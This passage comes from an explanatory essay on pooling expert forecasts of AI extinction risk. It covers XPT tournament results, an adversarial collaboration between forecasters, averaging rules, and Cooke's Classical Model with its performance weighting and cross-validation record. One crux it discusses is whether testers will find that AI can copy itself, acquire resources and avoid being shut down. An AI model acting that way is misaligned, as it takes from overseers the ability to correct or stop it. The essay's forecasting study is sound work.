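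|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 88 | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 29 | 3% |
| General existential-risk experts | 15 | 4.75% |

The tournament also produced figures for extinction from all causes by 2100, which were 6% among experts of every kind and 1% among superforecasters. It is easy to confuse these with the figures for extinction by AI, partly because the AI experts' median for extinction by AI was also 6% in the first stage. At one point in the interview, Karger mistakenly gives 6% and 1% as the figures for AI.

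Superforecasters have good records, but on questions that resolved within about two years. AI experts know the technology. General existential-risk experts, who study threats to humanity as a whole, have probably thought about AI catastrophe longest, but they are also the most exposed to career self-selection. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on the 38 nearer-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

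Even good forecasters disagree with each other. A comment under Hadshar's summary points to Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record. Thirteen of its members put the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe happens before AI is advanced enough. XPT's superforecasters put the probability of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 at 2.13%. A takeover need not kill that many people, but that difference is probably not enough to explain a twelvefold gap.

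The latest comparable figures are the 2026 medians from the institute's standing panel, which put the same mass-death outcome at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The AI experts' median in XPT was 12%, with no condition about the speed of progress. The lower 2026 figures don't show that experts have become less worried, because the institute recruited different people and asked a different question. To get a single figure from the 2026 panel, a reader would also have to estimate how likely rapid progress is.

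### What the discussion changed

In the first stage of XPT, the AI experts' median for extinction by AI by 2100 was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

Some of that change had causes other than argument. News during the tournament may have reassured some experts, and if those with the highest estimates were more likely to drop out, the median would fall without anyone changing their mind. Karger thinks the people who left would have changed their estimates little anyway, so the final figures are close to what a full group would have given. Karger and colleagues conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views.

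The format may have made persuasion harder. One participant recalled working in a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten the details. So the Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and more contact between them. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes that project, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025) covers the limits of the method.

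The organisers recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. For eight weeks the participants read, forecast, wrote to one another and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

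The concerned and sceptical participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that leaves the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below a million for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than AI catastrophe as used here because it leaves out a permanent loss of control that most people survive. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and ordinary people had paid more attention to the danger since GPT-4 came out.

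The two groups also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, and focused on those that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

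The sceptics' numbers help to explain why. They gave such a finding only about a 1% chance, and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. To be consistent, they would have to lower their estimate to about 0.09% if there were no such finding. They therefore expected to learn almost nothing from the question, although the unlikely finding would raise their estimate tenfold.

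Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. They also largely agreed that powerful AI is coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics put the chance of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years at 30%, compared with 40% in the concerned group. These outcomes included extinction, a halving of the population and a collapse in well-being. But the concerned participants expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

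The groups started from different views of the world. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. Concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. More debate may therefore have little effect. But this can't show how most experts would respond, because there were only 22 participants and the organisers chose some of them for their strong disagreement.

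### Three ways to average

Someone who still wants one figure from XPT can weight the three groups in the table equally and pool their medians by any of three common rules.

The arithmetic mean of the three medians is (0.38% + 3% + 4.75%)/3, or 2.7%. This rule suits a decision-maker who thinks one group is right about AI but has no idea which, because the mean is the overall probability if each group has a one-in-three chance of being right. High answers influence the mean most, as they did in ESPAI, where the mean was 16.2%.

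**The geometric mean of odds.** This rule converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which are about 0.0038, 0.0309 and 0.0499 here. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives pooled odds of 0.018, or a probability of 1.8%. The rule suits forecasters who have all thought carefully about the same evidence but differ by some factor in how strongly they read it. If a discovery doubles everyone's odds, the pooled odds also double, so it doesn't matter whether the forecasts are combined before or after the discovery.

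This rule's weakness is that very low answers can dominate. If the superforecasters' median were one in a billion, the geometric mean would fall to 0.012%, while the arithmetic mean would be 2.6%. A single answer of zero makes the result zero, and some superforecasters gave zero for extinction by AI by 2030. Analysts have to replace each zero with some small number, and their choice matters. If ten people in a group of 88 answered zero, replacing each zero with one in a quadrillion instead of one in a million would cut the pooled odds by a factor of about ten.

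The median of the three figures is 3%. A median is a sensible choice when some answers may be careless, mistyped or exaggerated for effect, because one extreme answer hardly moves it. But it also doesn't respond to serious disagreement. The median here would be 3% whether the superforecasters said 0.38%, 2.9% or one in a billion.

All three rules give a figure between the lowest and highest answers, which can be wrong when experts have separate pieces of evidence. Suppose two experts both start at 1%, and each then finds an independent clue that triples the odds. Both will say 2.9%, so any average will also be 2.9%. Someone who knew both clues would multiply the odds by nine and get 8.3%. Most AI experts read the same papers and hear the same arguments, so this effect is probably small, but no averaging rule can detect it.

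Organisers sometimes combine answers in different ways within one survey. In ESPAI, Grace and colleagues forecast when AI will reach a milestone by fitting a curve to each respondent's answers and taking the arithmetic mean of the curves, but the survey's best-known figure for extinction is a median. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three rounds. The arithmetic mean of the experts' estimates was a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments took no new measures. This figure is not comparable with an estimate of extinction, because the threshold for "catastrophic" was, for example, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Because it is a mean, it is also hard to compare with medians from other surveys, even for the same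 outcome.

### One person, one vote

Giving each group equal weight may seem arbitrary when one has 88 members and another 15. The obvious alternative is to count every person once. For simplicity, the next table treats every member of a group as holding the group's median estimate. The last column shows the result if the organisers had found 88 AI experts and 29 superforecasters instead of the reverse.

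| Rule | Each group counts equally | Each person counts equally | Each person counts equally, with the two group sizes swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.7% | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.8% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Median | 3% | 0.38% | 3% |

Weighting every person equally gives the largest group the most influence. Superforecasters make up two-thirds of the 132 people, so the median of the whole pool is their figure. If the organisers had recruited in the opposite proportions, the median would be eight times as high without any change in opinions about AI.

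XPT's group sizes depended on how many people the institute could reach, how many questions it asked on each subject and who was willing to stay for four months, none of which indicates who is right. Giving every expert equal weight makes sense when the aim is to describe a population and the sample represents it, as in a survey of AI researchers, but it makes little sense for combining groups that organisers recruited separately.

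Equal weights for groups aren't neutral either, because the analyst has to decide what counts as a group. Merging the AI experts and the general existential-risk experts into one group with a figure of 3.9% lowers the arithmetic mean with the superforecasters from 2.7% to 2.1%. If the analyst leaves the superforecasters out, all three rules give 3.8% or 3.9%. Anyone who reports a pooled figure should therefore name the groups, their weights and the rule.

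### What a median leaves out

Pooling the groups' medians also discards most of the disagreement, which is within the groups. In XPT's public data, the highest superforecaster estimate of extinction by AI by 2100 is about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. The AI experts' estimates vary less, but apart from two very low ones they are spread fairly evenly from one in a thousand to near certainty. Readers could take the experts' median of 3% as the typical view, when many of them think the risk is negligible or overwhelming.

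The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, but one of them gave 21.9% in the first stage. That answer alone would add about 0.25 percentage points to an average over 88 people, which is about 2,500 times the group's median. The institute's chart for the question doesn't show that answer, because its charts stop a little above the 95th percentile of answers.

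A reader could fairly dismiss one such answer as a slip or an eccentricity, but the median also hides high answers when a quarter or a third of the group gives them. If 51 people say 1% and 49 say 50%, the median is 1%, and the arithmetic mean is 25%. A government that relied on the median would ignore almost half of its advisers. Organisers can avoid this by publishing the whole distribution, or at least the quartiles and the share of people above a few thresholds, as ESPAI does with the share who answer 10% or more.

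### The case against combining

Some specialists in expert judgment think analysts often shouldn't combine answers at all. David Keith argued in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996) that the share of experts who hold a view is not proportional to the probability that the view is correct. If experts disagree because they have different models of how the world works, an average of their probabilities doesn't correspond to any model. M. Granger Morgan made a similar case in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy* (2014), and recommended running the analysis separately with each expert's judgment to see whether the conclusion changes.

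A study published in 1995 asked 16 climate scientists how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet. Nearly all gave wide ranges centred on a few degrees, but one gave a narrow range close to zero. Averaging their answers would have produced a slightly lower and wider range than most of them gave, and hidden a dispute about the physics.

The objection applies well to the dispute about AI. In the institute's follow-up, the concerned group ended at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. The arithmetic mean of these estimates is 10%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%. Neither group would accept either figure, and the choice between them depends on a mathematical convention rather than any fact about AI.

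The main argument for combining the estimates openly is that decision-makers will combine them anyway, without saying how. Karger argues that people who debate AI policy already rely on forecasts but rarely state them. Researchers can also weight the groups for their readers without meaning to. Saeri and colleagues write that forecasters in the XPT estimated "roughly a 3% chance" of extinction from AI this century. That is the AI experts' median, so they in effect give AI experts all the weight and superforecasters, the tournament's largest group, none.

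The choice of which experts to count and how to combine their estimates can matter when deciding whether to adopt a safety rule that is worthwhile only if the probability of extinction by AI is above some threshold.

- **If the threshold is 0.1%**, all three XPT medians are above it, and the rule is worth adopting whichever group is right.
- **If it is 10%**, all three are below it, and the rule is not worth its cost.
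- **If it is 2%**, both groups of experts favour the rule and the superforecasters oppose it. The arithmetic mean and the median of the three groups favour it, and the geometric mean of odds does not.

In the first two cases the government can follow Keith and Morgan and leave the disagreement unresolved. Many real choices about AI may be like this. One sceptic in the follow-up wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and both superforecasters and experts in XPT saw AI as a priority for extra spending.

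At a threshold of 2%, however, whatever the government decides implies a set of weights. Under an arithmetic mean that treats the two expert groups alike, rejecting the rule means giving the superforecasters more than 54% of the weight. Officials might defend that figure if they had to state it, but they may never notice that they have chosen one.

Analysts should first work out which decision each group's estimate supports. If the decisions differ, they should publish the separate results alongside any pooled figure and justify the weights. Weighting groups equally or by headcount is hard to justify because neither method depends on how good anyone's judgment is. Roger Cooke's Classical Model instead weights experts by how well they answer questions whose answers the analyst already knows.

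## How the Classical Model scores and weights experts

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the Classical Model at Delft University of Technology and set it out in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. It is the best-known form of structured expert judgment, which elicits experts' uncertainty by a fixed, documented procedure so that other people can check and combine the results. By 2018 more than 100 panels had used it, on subjects such as nuclear accidents, volcanoes and dams. It is named after classical statistics because it treats each expert as a hypothesis and tests it against data.

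### Choosing the panel and writing the questions

An analyst recruits the experts and runs the procedure. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes a 2012 study of the harm done by species that arrived in North America's Great Lakes by ship. The research team searched the scientific literature, asked senior researchers for names, and recruited nine academics, consultants and government scientists.

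The experts and the analyst agree in advance to accept whatever the procedure produces as the group's statement of uncertainty. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, call this rational consensus. Experts don't have to adopt the result as a personal belief, but anyone who later rejects it must show that the method broke a rule of scientific procedure, for example by hiding data from reviewers or favouring some experts from the start.

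The analyst then writes target questions, which ask for quantities that a decision-maker needs but nobody can measure in practice. Cooke and Goossens give the example of a substance's toxicity to people, which researchers can't test directly, though they can test the substance on other species. A subject with no related measurements, such as the wishes of a god, has no experts in this sense.

Seed questions come from the same field as the target questions, and the analyst knows their true answers or soon will. The Great Lakes panel had 41 target questions and 13 seeds. The seeds covered 2006 figures that government agencies had not yet published, such as the weight of fish landed and the number of days people spent fishing. The target questions covered the same quantities in 2025, and what they would have been without the invasive species. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food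 prices* (2019) used past changes in food prices as seeds for questions about future changes.

Good seed questions are hard to find. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, consider predictions in the experts' own field the most desirable. For a panel on childhood vaccination that meets in November, the analyst could ask for figures that the World Health Organization will publish in December. Past facts from the same field, or predictions from a neighbouring one, are acceptable. Past facts from a neighbouring field are a last resort. General knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, don't work. Colson and Cooke report that experts do no better than other people on such questions, and that how well experts do on them doesn't predict how well they will do in their own field.

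### Three numbers for every question

For every question, each expert gives a 5% point, a 50% point and a 95% point. For example, an expert might answer 20, 35 and 50 when asked what percentage of a region's homes will lose power in a severe storm. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true figure is below 20, a 50% chance that it is below 35, and a 5% chance that it is above 50. Her 90% range is 20 to 50.

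The three points divide the possible answers into four intervals. Whatever numbers an expert chooses, the probabilities of the intervals are always *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

Very small percentages cause problems in the Classical Model. An expert who thinks a figure is close to zero may give 0 as the 5% point, which implies a one-in-20 chance that the figure is zero or less. Hanea and Nane say the analyst should explain this problem, and that analysts otherwise add a tiny amount to the answer. They also note that the standard method applies only to quantities on a continuous scale. Cooke proposed a version for the probabilities of events, but it needs many more seed questions and analysts have rarely used it.

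### Scoring statistical accuracy

Once the true answers to the seeds are available, the analyst counts how many fall in each of an expert's four intervals. With 20 seeds, an expert whose probabilities are right should expect one truth below her 5% points, nine in each of the middle intervals and one above her 95% points. The first formula measures how far the observed shares diverge from the expected ones:

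I(*s*, *p*) = *s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/*p*₂) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/*p*₃) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄)

The observed shares of truths in the four intervals are *s*₁ to *s*₄, the expected shares are *p*₁ to *p*₄, and ln is the natural logarithm. An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. The divergence I(*s*, *p*) is zero when the two sets of shares match and grows as they move apart. The second formula turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

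statistical accuracy = P(χ²₃ > 2*M* × I(*s*, *p*))

Here *M* is the number of seeds, P means "the probability that", and χ²₃ is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom. If an expert's probabilities are accurate and the seeds are independent, 2*M* × I(*s*, *p*) approximately follows the distribution of χ²₃. It has three degrees of freedom because the four shares add up to 1, so any three determine the fourth. The score is therefore the chance that an expert with accurate probabilities would, through bad luck, match the expected shares at least as poorly as this expert did.

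Suppose Expert A's 20 truths fall 1, 9, 9 and 1 across the intervals. The observed shares equal the expected ones, the divergence is zero, and A scores 1.0. Expert B's truths fall 5, 5, 6 and 4, so nine of them lie outside B's 90% ranges when B should have expected two. The divergence is

0.25 ln(0.25/0.05) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.45) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.45) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.05) = 0.411

Multiplying by 2*M* = 40 gives 16.4. A chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 16.4 about nine times in 10,000, so B scores 0.0009.

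The score does not measure how close an expert's best guess is to the truth. Hanea and Nane imagine two experts who give the same answers to ten seed questions, except that one has four 50% points that are exactly right. A truth equal to the 50% point counts as falling below it, so these exact guesses upset the balance between the middle intervals and lower the score from 0.83 to 0.39. The two experts are about equally good, and Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into differences between scores above 0.05.

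### Scoring informativeness

Experts can score well on accuracy if their ranges contain the true values about as often as expected, even if those ranges are too wide to be useful. The second score, informativeness, measures how much narrower an expert's distribution is than a flat background distribution.

For each question, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's three points, and also the true answer if the question is a seed. Extending this interval by 10% at each end gives the background range. If the answers are percentages, the analyst can simply use 0 to 100. The expert's own distribution spreads 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the probability evenly within the four intervals. Informativeness is then

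*p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*r*₁) + *p*₂ ln(*p*₂/*r*₂) + *p*₃ ln(*p*₃/*r*₃) + *p*₄ ln(*p*₄/*r*₄)

where *r*₁ to *r*₄ are the fractions of the background range that the four intervals take up. The analyst averages the result over all the seeds.

If A answers the storm question with 20, 35 and 50, the intervals take up 0.20, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.50 of the range from 0 to 100, and the formula gives 0.8. If B answers 80, 84 and 88, the formula gives 2.0. An expert whose distribution matches the flat background scores zero. The score depends on how the probability is spread within the 90% range as well as on the range's width. In an example from Hanea and Nane, answers of 15, 17 and 75 score about the same as 40, 50 and 60, because the first expert puts almost half the probability between 15 and 17.

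When answers to one question differ by a factor of 10,000 or more, analysts usually switch to a background that is flat on a logarithmic scale. On a linear scale, the largest values would take up nearly the whole range.

### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is proportional to accuracy times informativeness, and it is zero if accuracy is below a cutoff, α:

*w* = accuracy × informativeness if accuracy ≥ α, and 0 otherwise

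Dividing each *w* by the sum of all the experts' *w* values makes the weights add up to 100%. Suppose A and B have average informativeness scores of 0.8 and 2.0 over the 20 seeds, the same as their scores on the storm question.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Truths in the four intervals | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 5, 5, 6, 4 |
| Statistical accuracy | 1.0 | 0.0009 |
| Informativeness | 0.8 | 2.0 |
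| Accuracy × informativeness | 0.8 | 0.0018 |
| Weight without a cutoff | 99.8% | 0.2% |

To choose the cutoff, the analyst tries each expert's accuracy score in turn. Each cutoff keeps a different set of experts and so produces a different combined distribution for every question. Because this includes the seed questions, the analyst can score each combination as if it were another expert, and keeps the cutoff that gives the highest product of accuracy and informativeness. With A and B there are two options. Dropping B leaves A alone, with a product of 0.8, while keeping B at a weight of 0.2% gives a combination that barely differs from A.

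In the Great Lakes study, the experts' accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 down to about two in a billion. The best cutoff left two experts, with weights of 65% and 35%. Their combination scored 0.928 for accuracy, the highest possible with 13 seed questions. An equal-weight combination of all nine experts scored 0.044.

This procedure often gives weight to very few experts. According to Colson and Cooke, one expert received all the weight in 15 of 33 studies. An expert with zero weight still affects the result, because everyone's answers help set the background range. Hanea and Nane describe a panel on ice sheets in which only two experts had any weight. Removing a third expert, whose weight was zero, from the panel cut the combination's accuracy from 0.7 to 0.3.

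Analysts who want to keep more experts can set the cutoff at a conventional level such as 0.05, or so low that no one is excluded. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, allows all three choices. Another variant calculates informativeness separately for each question, so experts who give a wide range on a subject they know less well have less influence on that question.

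No theorem guarantees that performance weights beat equal ones, as Cooke and Goossens acknowledge, so the case for them depends on their record.

### Averaging distributions

The combined distribution is a weighted average of the experts' distributions. For each value, the analyst multiplies each expert's probability of a lower figure by that expert's weight, then adds the results. The third row of this table shows the combined distribution for the storm question, and the last two rows show the results of two other rules.

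| Storm question | 5% point | 50% point | 95% point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| Expert B | 80 | 84 | 88 |
| Distributions averaged with weights of 99.8% and 0.2% | 20 | 35 | 52 |
| Distributions averaged with equal weights | 21 | 62 | 88 |
| The three points averaged with equal weights | 50 | 60 | 69 |

Averaging the experts' points, as in the last row, is simpler but can produce a confident answer that no expert believes. The averaged points put 90% of the probability between 50 and 69, while A and B each gave that span less than 2%. Averaging the distributions keeps both experts' views, and the wide range from 21 to 88 reflects their disagreement. The averaged distribution's midpoint of 62 is still the kind of average David Keith warned about, since neither expert thinks a figure near 62 is likely.

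Some researchers prefer to average experts' points rather than their distributions because the result is narrower and seems more useful. Colson and Cooke tested both methods on 33 studies, giving every expert equal weight. Averaging points produced an accuracy score below 0.05 in 18 studies, while the lowest score from averaging distributions was 0.04.

### Why accuracy dominates

Accuracy scores change much faster than informativeness scores. With 20 seeds, an expert scores 1.0 for accuracy if two true values fall outside the 90% ranges, one above and one below. If the misses are still evenly split, the score is 0.62 for four misses, 0.10 for six, 0.006 for eight and 0.0001 for ten. Informativeness usually varies by a factor of about three within a panel. Because the analyst multiplies the two scores, a large difference in accuracy nearly always decides the weights, and informativeness matters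 mainly between experts of similar accuracy. B was two and a half times as informative as A but received almost no weight.

Cooke designed it this way because narrow ranges in the wrong place are worse than useless to a decision-maker. It also discourages experts from exaggerating their confidence to gain influence. Suppose A's real beliefs are accurate and roughly bell-shaped. The table shows the typical result if A reports them honestly, or halves or doubles the width of every range.

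| What A reports | Truths outside the 90% ranges | Accuracy | Informativeness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real beliefs | 2 of 20 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Ranges half as wide | 8 of 20 | 0.006 | 1.41 | 0.008 |
| Ranges twice as wide | 0 of 20 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.06 |

Halving the ranges would make A's product about 95 times smaller, and doubling them would make it about 12 times smaller. In general, the weight is a proper scoring rule, like the one that determined bonuses in the XPT. Cooke proved this for the long run, with many seeds. The proof requires a cutoff, so it no longer applies if an analyst decides after seeing the scores to include everybody. Critics also object that the accuracy score on its own is not a proper scoring rule.

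Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, usually score each question separately. Cooke argues that these rules encourage honesty but are a poor way to choose between experts. Someone who gives heads a 50% chance on each of 100 coin tosses gets the same total score whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, although 100 heads would be overwhelming evidence that the forecasts were wrong. The Classical Model avoids this by scoring the whole set of answers together.

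Analysts could get a higher-scoring combination by ignoring the experts' individual scores and searching for the best mixture. Cooke and Goossens reject this because it makes each expert's influence look haphazard. In a study of office rents, the most accurate and third most accurate experts would have made a better pair than the top two. The cutoff doesn't allow that pair because it can't exclude an expert and keep a less accurate one.

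### How many seeds are enough

Cooke recommended eight to ten seed questions, and ten became the usual number. Hanea and Nane now advise at least 15 for a study with up to 35 target questions and a workshop of a day or more. With ten seeds, the expected number of true values below an expert's 5% points is 0.5. The actual number must be whole, so the observed shares can't match the expected ones exactly, and the highest possible calibration score is 0.83. It takes 20 seeds to reach 1.0. The chi-square distribution is also only a rough approximation with ten seeds.

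Ten seeds can still expose a badly overconfident expert. Colson and Cooke calculate that if an expert's 90% ranges are accurate, there is a 7% chance that three or more of the ten true values will fall outside them. The chance is 1% for four or more and 0.2% for five or more. Cooke accepts that ten seeds allow only coarse distinctions, but argues that this is usually enough because experts on the same panel tend to differ enormously.

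Critics want many more questions. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, cite Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe's estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments, which is more than any panel could make. The two sides are partly talking about different tasks, since telling expert A from expert B is far easier than ranking two fairly good experts.

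Adding seeds helps less if they are related. The accuracy formula assumes independence, but analysts often ask for the same indicator in several regions or years. If an unexpected recession lowers the indicator in all of them, an expert with sound ranges can miss on many seeds because of one event. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, estimated that in three social-science studies, 18 to 21 seeds carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If B's 20 seeds carried only as much information as 12 independent ones, B's accuracy score would rise from 0.0009 to about 0.02, and B's weight from 0.2% to about 5%. Calleo calculates that if every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of seeds carries more information than about 15 independent ones.

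### Procedures that use discussion

The Classical Model lets experts discuss what the questions mean, but each of them answers alone and a formula combines the answers. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which the statisticians Jeremy Oakley and Tony O'Hagan developed, relies on discussion to combine them. Williams and colleagues describe the steps:

1. A facilitator trains the experts in probability and gives them a practice problem.
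2. The experts declare their interests, their expertise and the evidence they are using.
3. Each expert privately gives a minimum, a maximum, a median and two quartiles for the quantity.
4. The facilitator fits a distribution to each expert's answers and shows them all to the group.
5. The experts discuss their differences and agree on one distribution. The facilitator explains what it implies, and they revise it if necessary.

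In step 3, experts can instead build a histogram by placing chips in a grid, which SHELF calls the roulette method. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017) recommends a different technique for step 5, in which the group agrees on the probability that the quantity is below each of three values. SHELF is common in medicine, and over half the clinical-trial publications in *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025) used some version of it.

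Experts who still disagree after a long discussion may not accept any single distribution as their own. SHELF therefore asks them what a rational impartial observer would believe after seeing all the evidence and hearing the whole discussion. Two experts who put a risk at 0.1% and 20% could both accept that such an observer would be very uncertain, without changing their own estimates.

Discussion lets experts correct misunderstandings and put separate clues together, which no weighting formula can do. Hartley (2020), in *Bayesian hierarchical modelling for structured expert judgement*, adds that experts are more likely to stand behind a result they produced themselves, but lists groupthink and deference to senior people among the dangers. Because the experts combine their views in conversation, nobody can repeat the calculation later with different weights. Standard SHELF also has no seed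 questions, so a group that agrees on a narrow, overconfident distribution receives no warning.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines discussion with a formula. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies a typical version to models of AI risk. Each expert first studies the background material alone and submits an estimate with written reasons. The facilitator then leads a discussion of the estimates and the reasons behind them. Next, the experts privately give second estimates, which the facilitator combines mathematically. The XPT followed a similar pattern.

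IDEA asks experts only for a second estimate, so those who remain unconvinced can keep their original answers. Analysts can choose how to combine the answers. Some take a plain average or a median, and others add seed questions and use the Classical Model's weights. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) points out two drawbacks of using the Classical Model here. Seed questions make the work considerably longer for everyone, and the model's formula assumes that the experts' judgments are independent, which is harder to defend after they have tried to persuade one another.

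## What the record of performance weighting shows

Outsiders can check how well the Classical Model's weights perform, because Cooke has published the experts' answers from dozens of studies alongside the correct answers to the seed questions.

Most experts in performance-weighting studies fail the test of statistical accuracy. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) examined 49 studies conducted since 2006, on subjects from gas pipelines to childhood obesity. Only 133 of the 516 experts, or 26%, scored at least 0.05 for statistical accuracy. About 490 would have reached that score if all of them had stated accurate ranges. Most panels still had one or two members who passed. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared the best and worst expert in each of 33 studies, and the best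 one's accuracy score was typically 890,000 times as high.

Equal weighting is still hard to beat on accuracy when the experts on a panel are overconfident. Their narrow ranges fall in different places, so averaging their distributions produces one wide range that usually contains the truth.

### Scoring the weights on fresh questions

Colson and Cooke first scored both kinds of combination on the same seed questions used to set the weights. Performance weighting did better in 32 of the 33 studies, and its combined score (accuracy times informativeness) was typically 3.4 times as high. This comparison favors performance weighting because the analyst chose the experts who do best on those questions.

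Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how the method performs on questions not used to set the weights. Cooke (2008) called this the most important issue Clemen raised. Target questions would be the best test, but their true answers rarely become known. Researchers therefore hold back some of the seed questions for testing, a technique called cross-validation.

Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and used them to predict the answer to the removed question. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in nine of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce nine or more wins about a fifth of the time. *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (Lin and Cheng, 2009) extended the test to 40 studies and found no significant difference between the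 methods.

Cooke disputes both the data and the design. His *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (2016) lists large discrepancies between the scores in an earlier paper by Lin and Cheng and the published ones. For a study of space debris, Lin and Cheng gave performance weighting a combined score of 0.000006, while the published score was 0.25.

Cooke objects that removing one seed at a time biases the test against performance weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well, so they get equal weights and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, based on the remaining nine tosses. The combined forecast for heads rises to 68%, which leaves only 32% for the removed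 tail. Likewise, removing a head leaves only a 32% forecast for that head. Over all ten tosses, the recalculated forecasts make the actual results nearly 90 times less probable than the original 50% forecast does. The example supports Cooke's objection, but it also shows how far a single question can move the weights.

To avoid relying on any one division of the seeds, Justin Eggstaff and colleagues took 62 studies and tried every possible way of splitting the seeds into a set for calculating weights and a set for scoring them. Colson and Cooke corrected some errors in Eggstaff's code and applied it to their 33 studies, concentrating on splits that use 80% of the seeds to set the weights. With ten seeds, there are 45 ways to choose eight. The code calculates weights from each set of eight, scores both combinations on the other two questions, and averages the 45 results. Two questions are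 a weak test of accuracy, but this affects both combinations equally.

| Who ran the test | Seeds held back for scoring | Studies in which performance weighting won |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen | One at a time | 9 of 14 |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | Every possible subset | 45 of 62 |
| Colson and Cooke | 20% | 26 of 33 |
| Cooke and colleagues | 20% | 42 of 49 |

If the methods were equally good, the chance of 26 or more wins in 33 studies would be about one in a thousand. The 49 studies include those 33, so the last two rows are not independent.

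Performance weighting's advantage over equal weighting shrinks on fresh questions, from 3.4 times to about 1.4 times in the 33 studies. The Great Lakes panel is an extreme case. On its own seed questions, the performance-weighted combination scored about 15 times as high as the equal-weight one, but in cross-validation it scored only 2% higher.

The advantage also comes entirely from narrower ranges. In the 49 studies, performance weighting averaged 0.43 for accuracy on the held-back seeds, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. Someone whose probabilities were exactly right would average 0.5, so neither figure is worrying, but equal weighting does slightly better. Performance weighting has the better combined score because its distributions are about twice as informative, which roughly halves the width of their 90% ranges. That might matter to an engineer deciding how high to build a sea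 wall, since a range half as wide can save a lot of concrete. Someone who only wants ranges that contain the truth as often as promised has no reason to prefer performance weighting.

### Distance from the true value

The cross-validation tallies are based on the Classical Model's own scoring system. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi also measured the distance between a combination's median and the true answer, a measure not used directly to set the weights.

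Their baseline is what many organisers would do without any special method, which is to take every expert's 50% point and average them. The 2019 working paper reports improvements over this baseline:

- 29% for averaging the experts' whole distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result;
- 43% for averaging the experts' 50% points with performance weights;
- 58% for averaging whole distributions with performance weights and taking the median.

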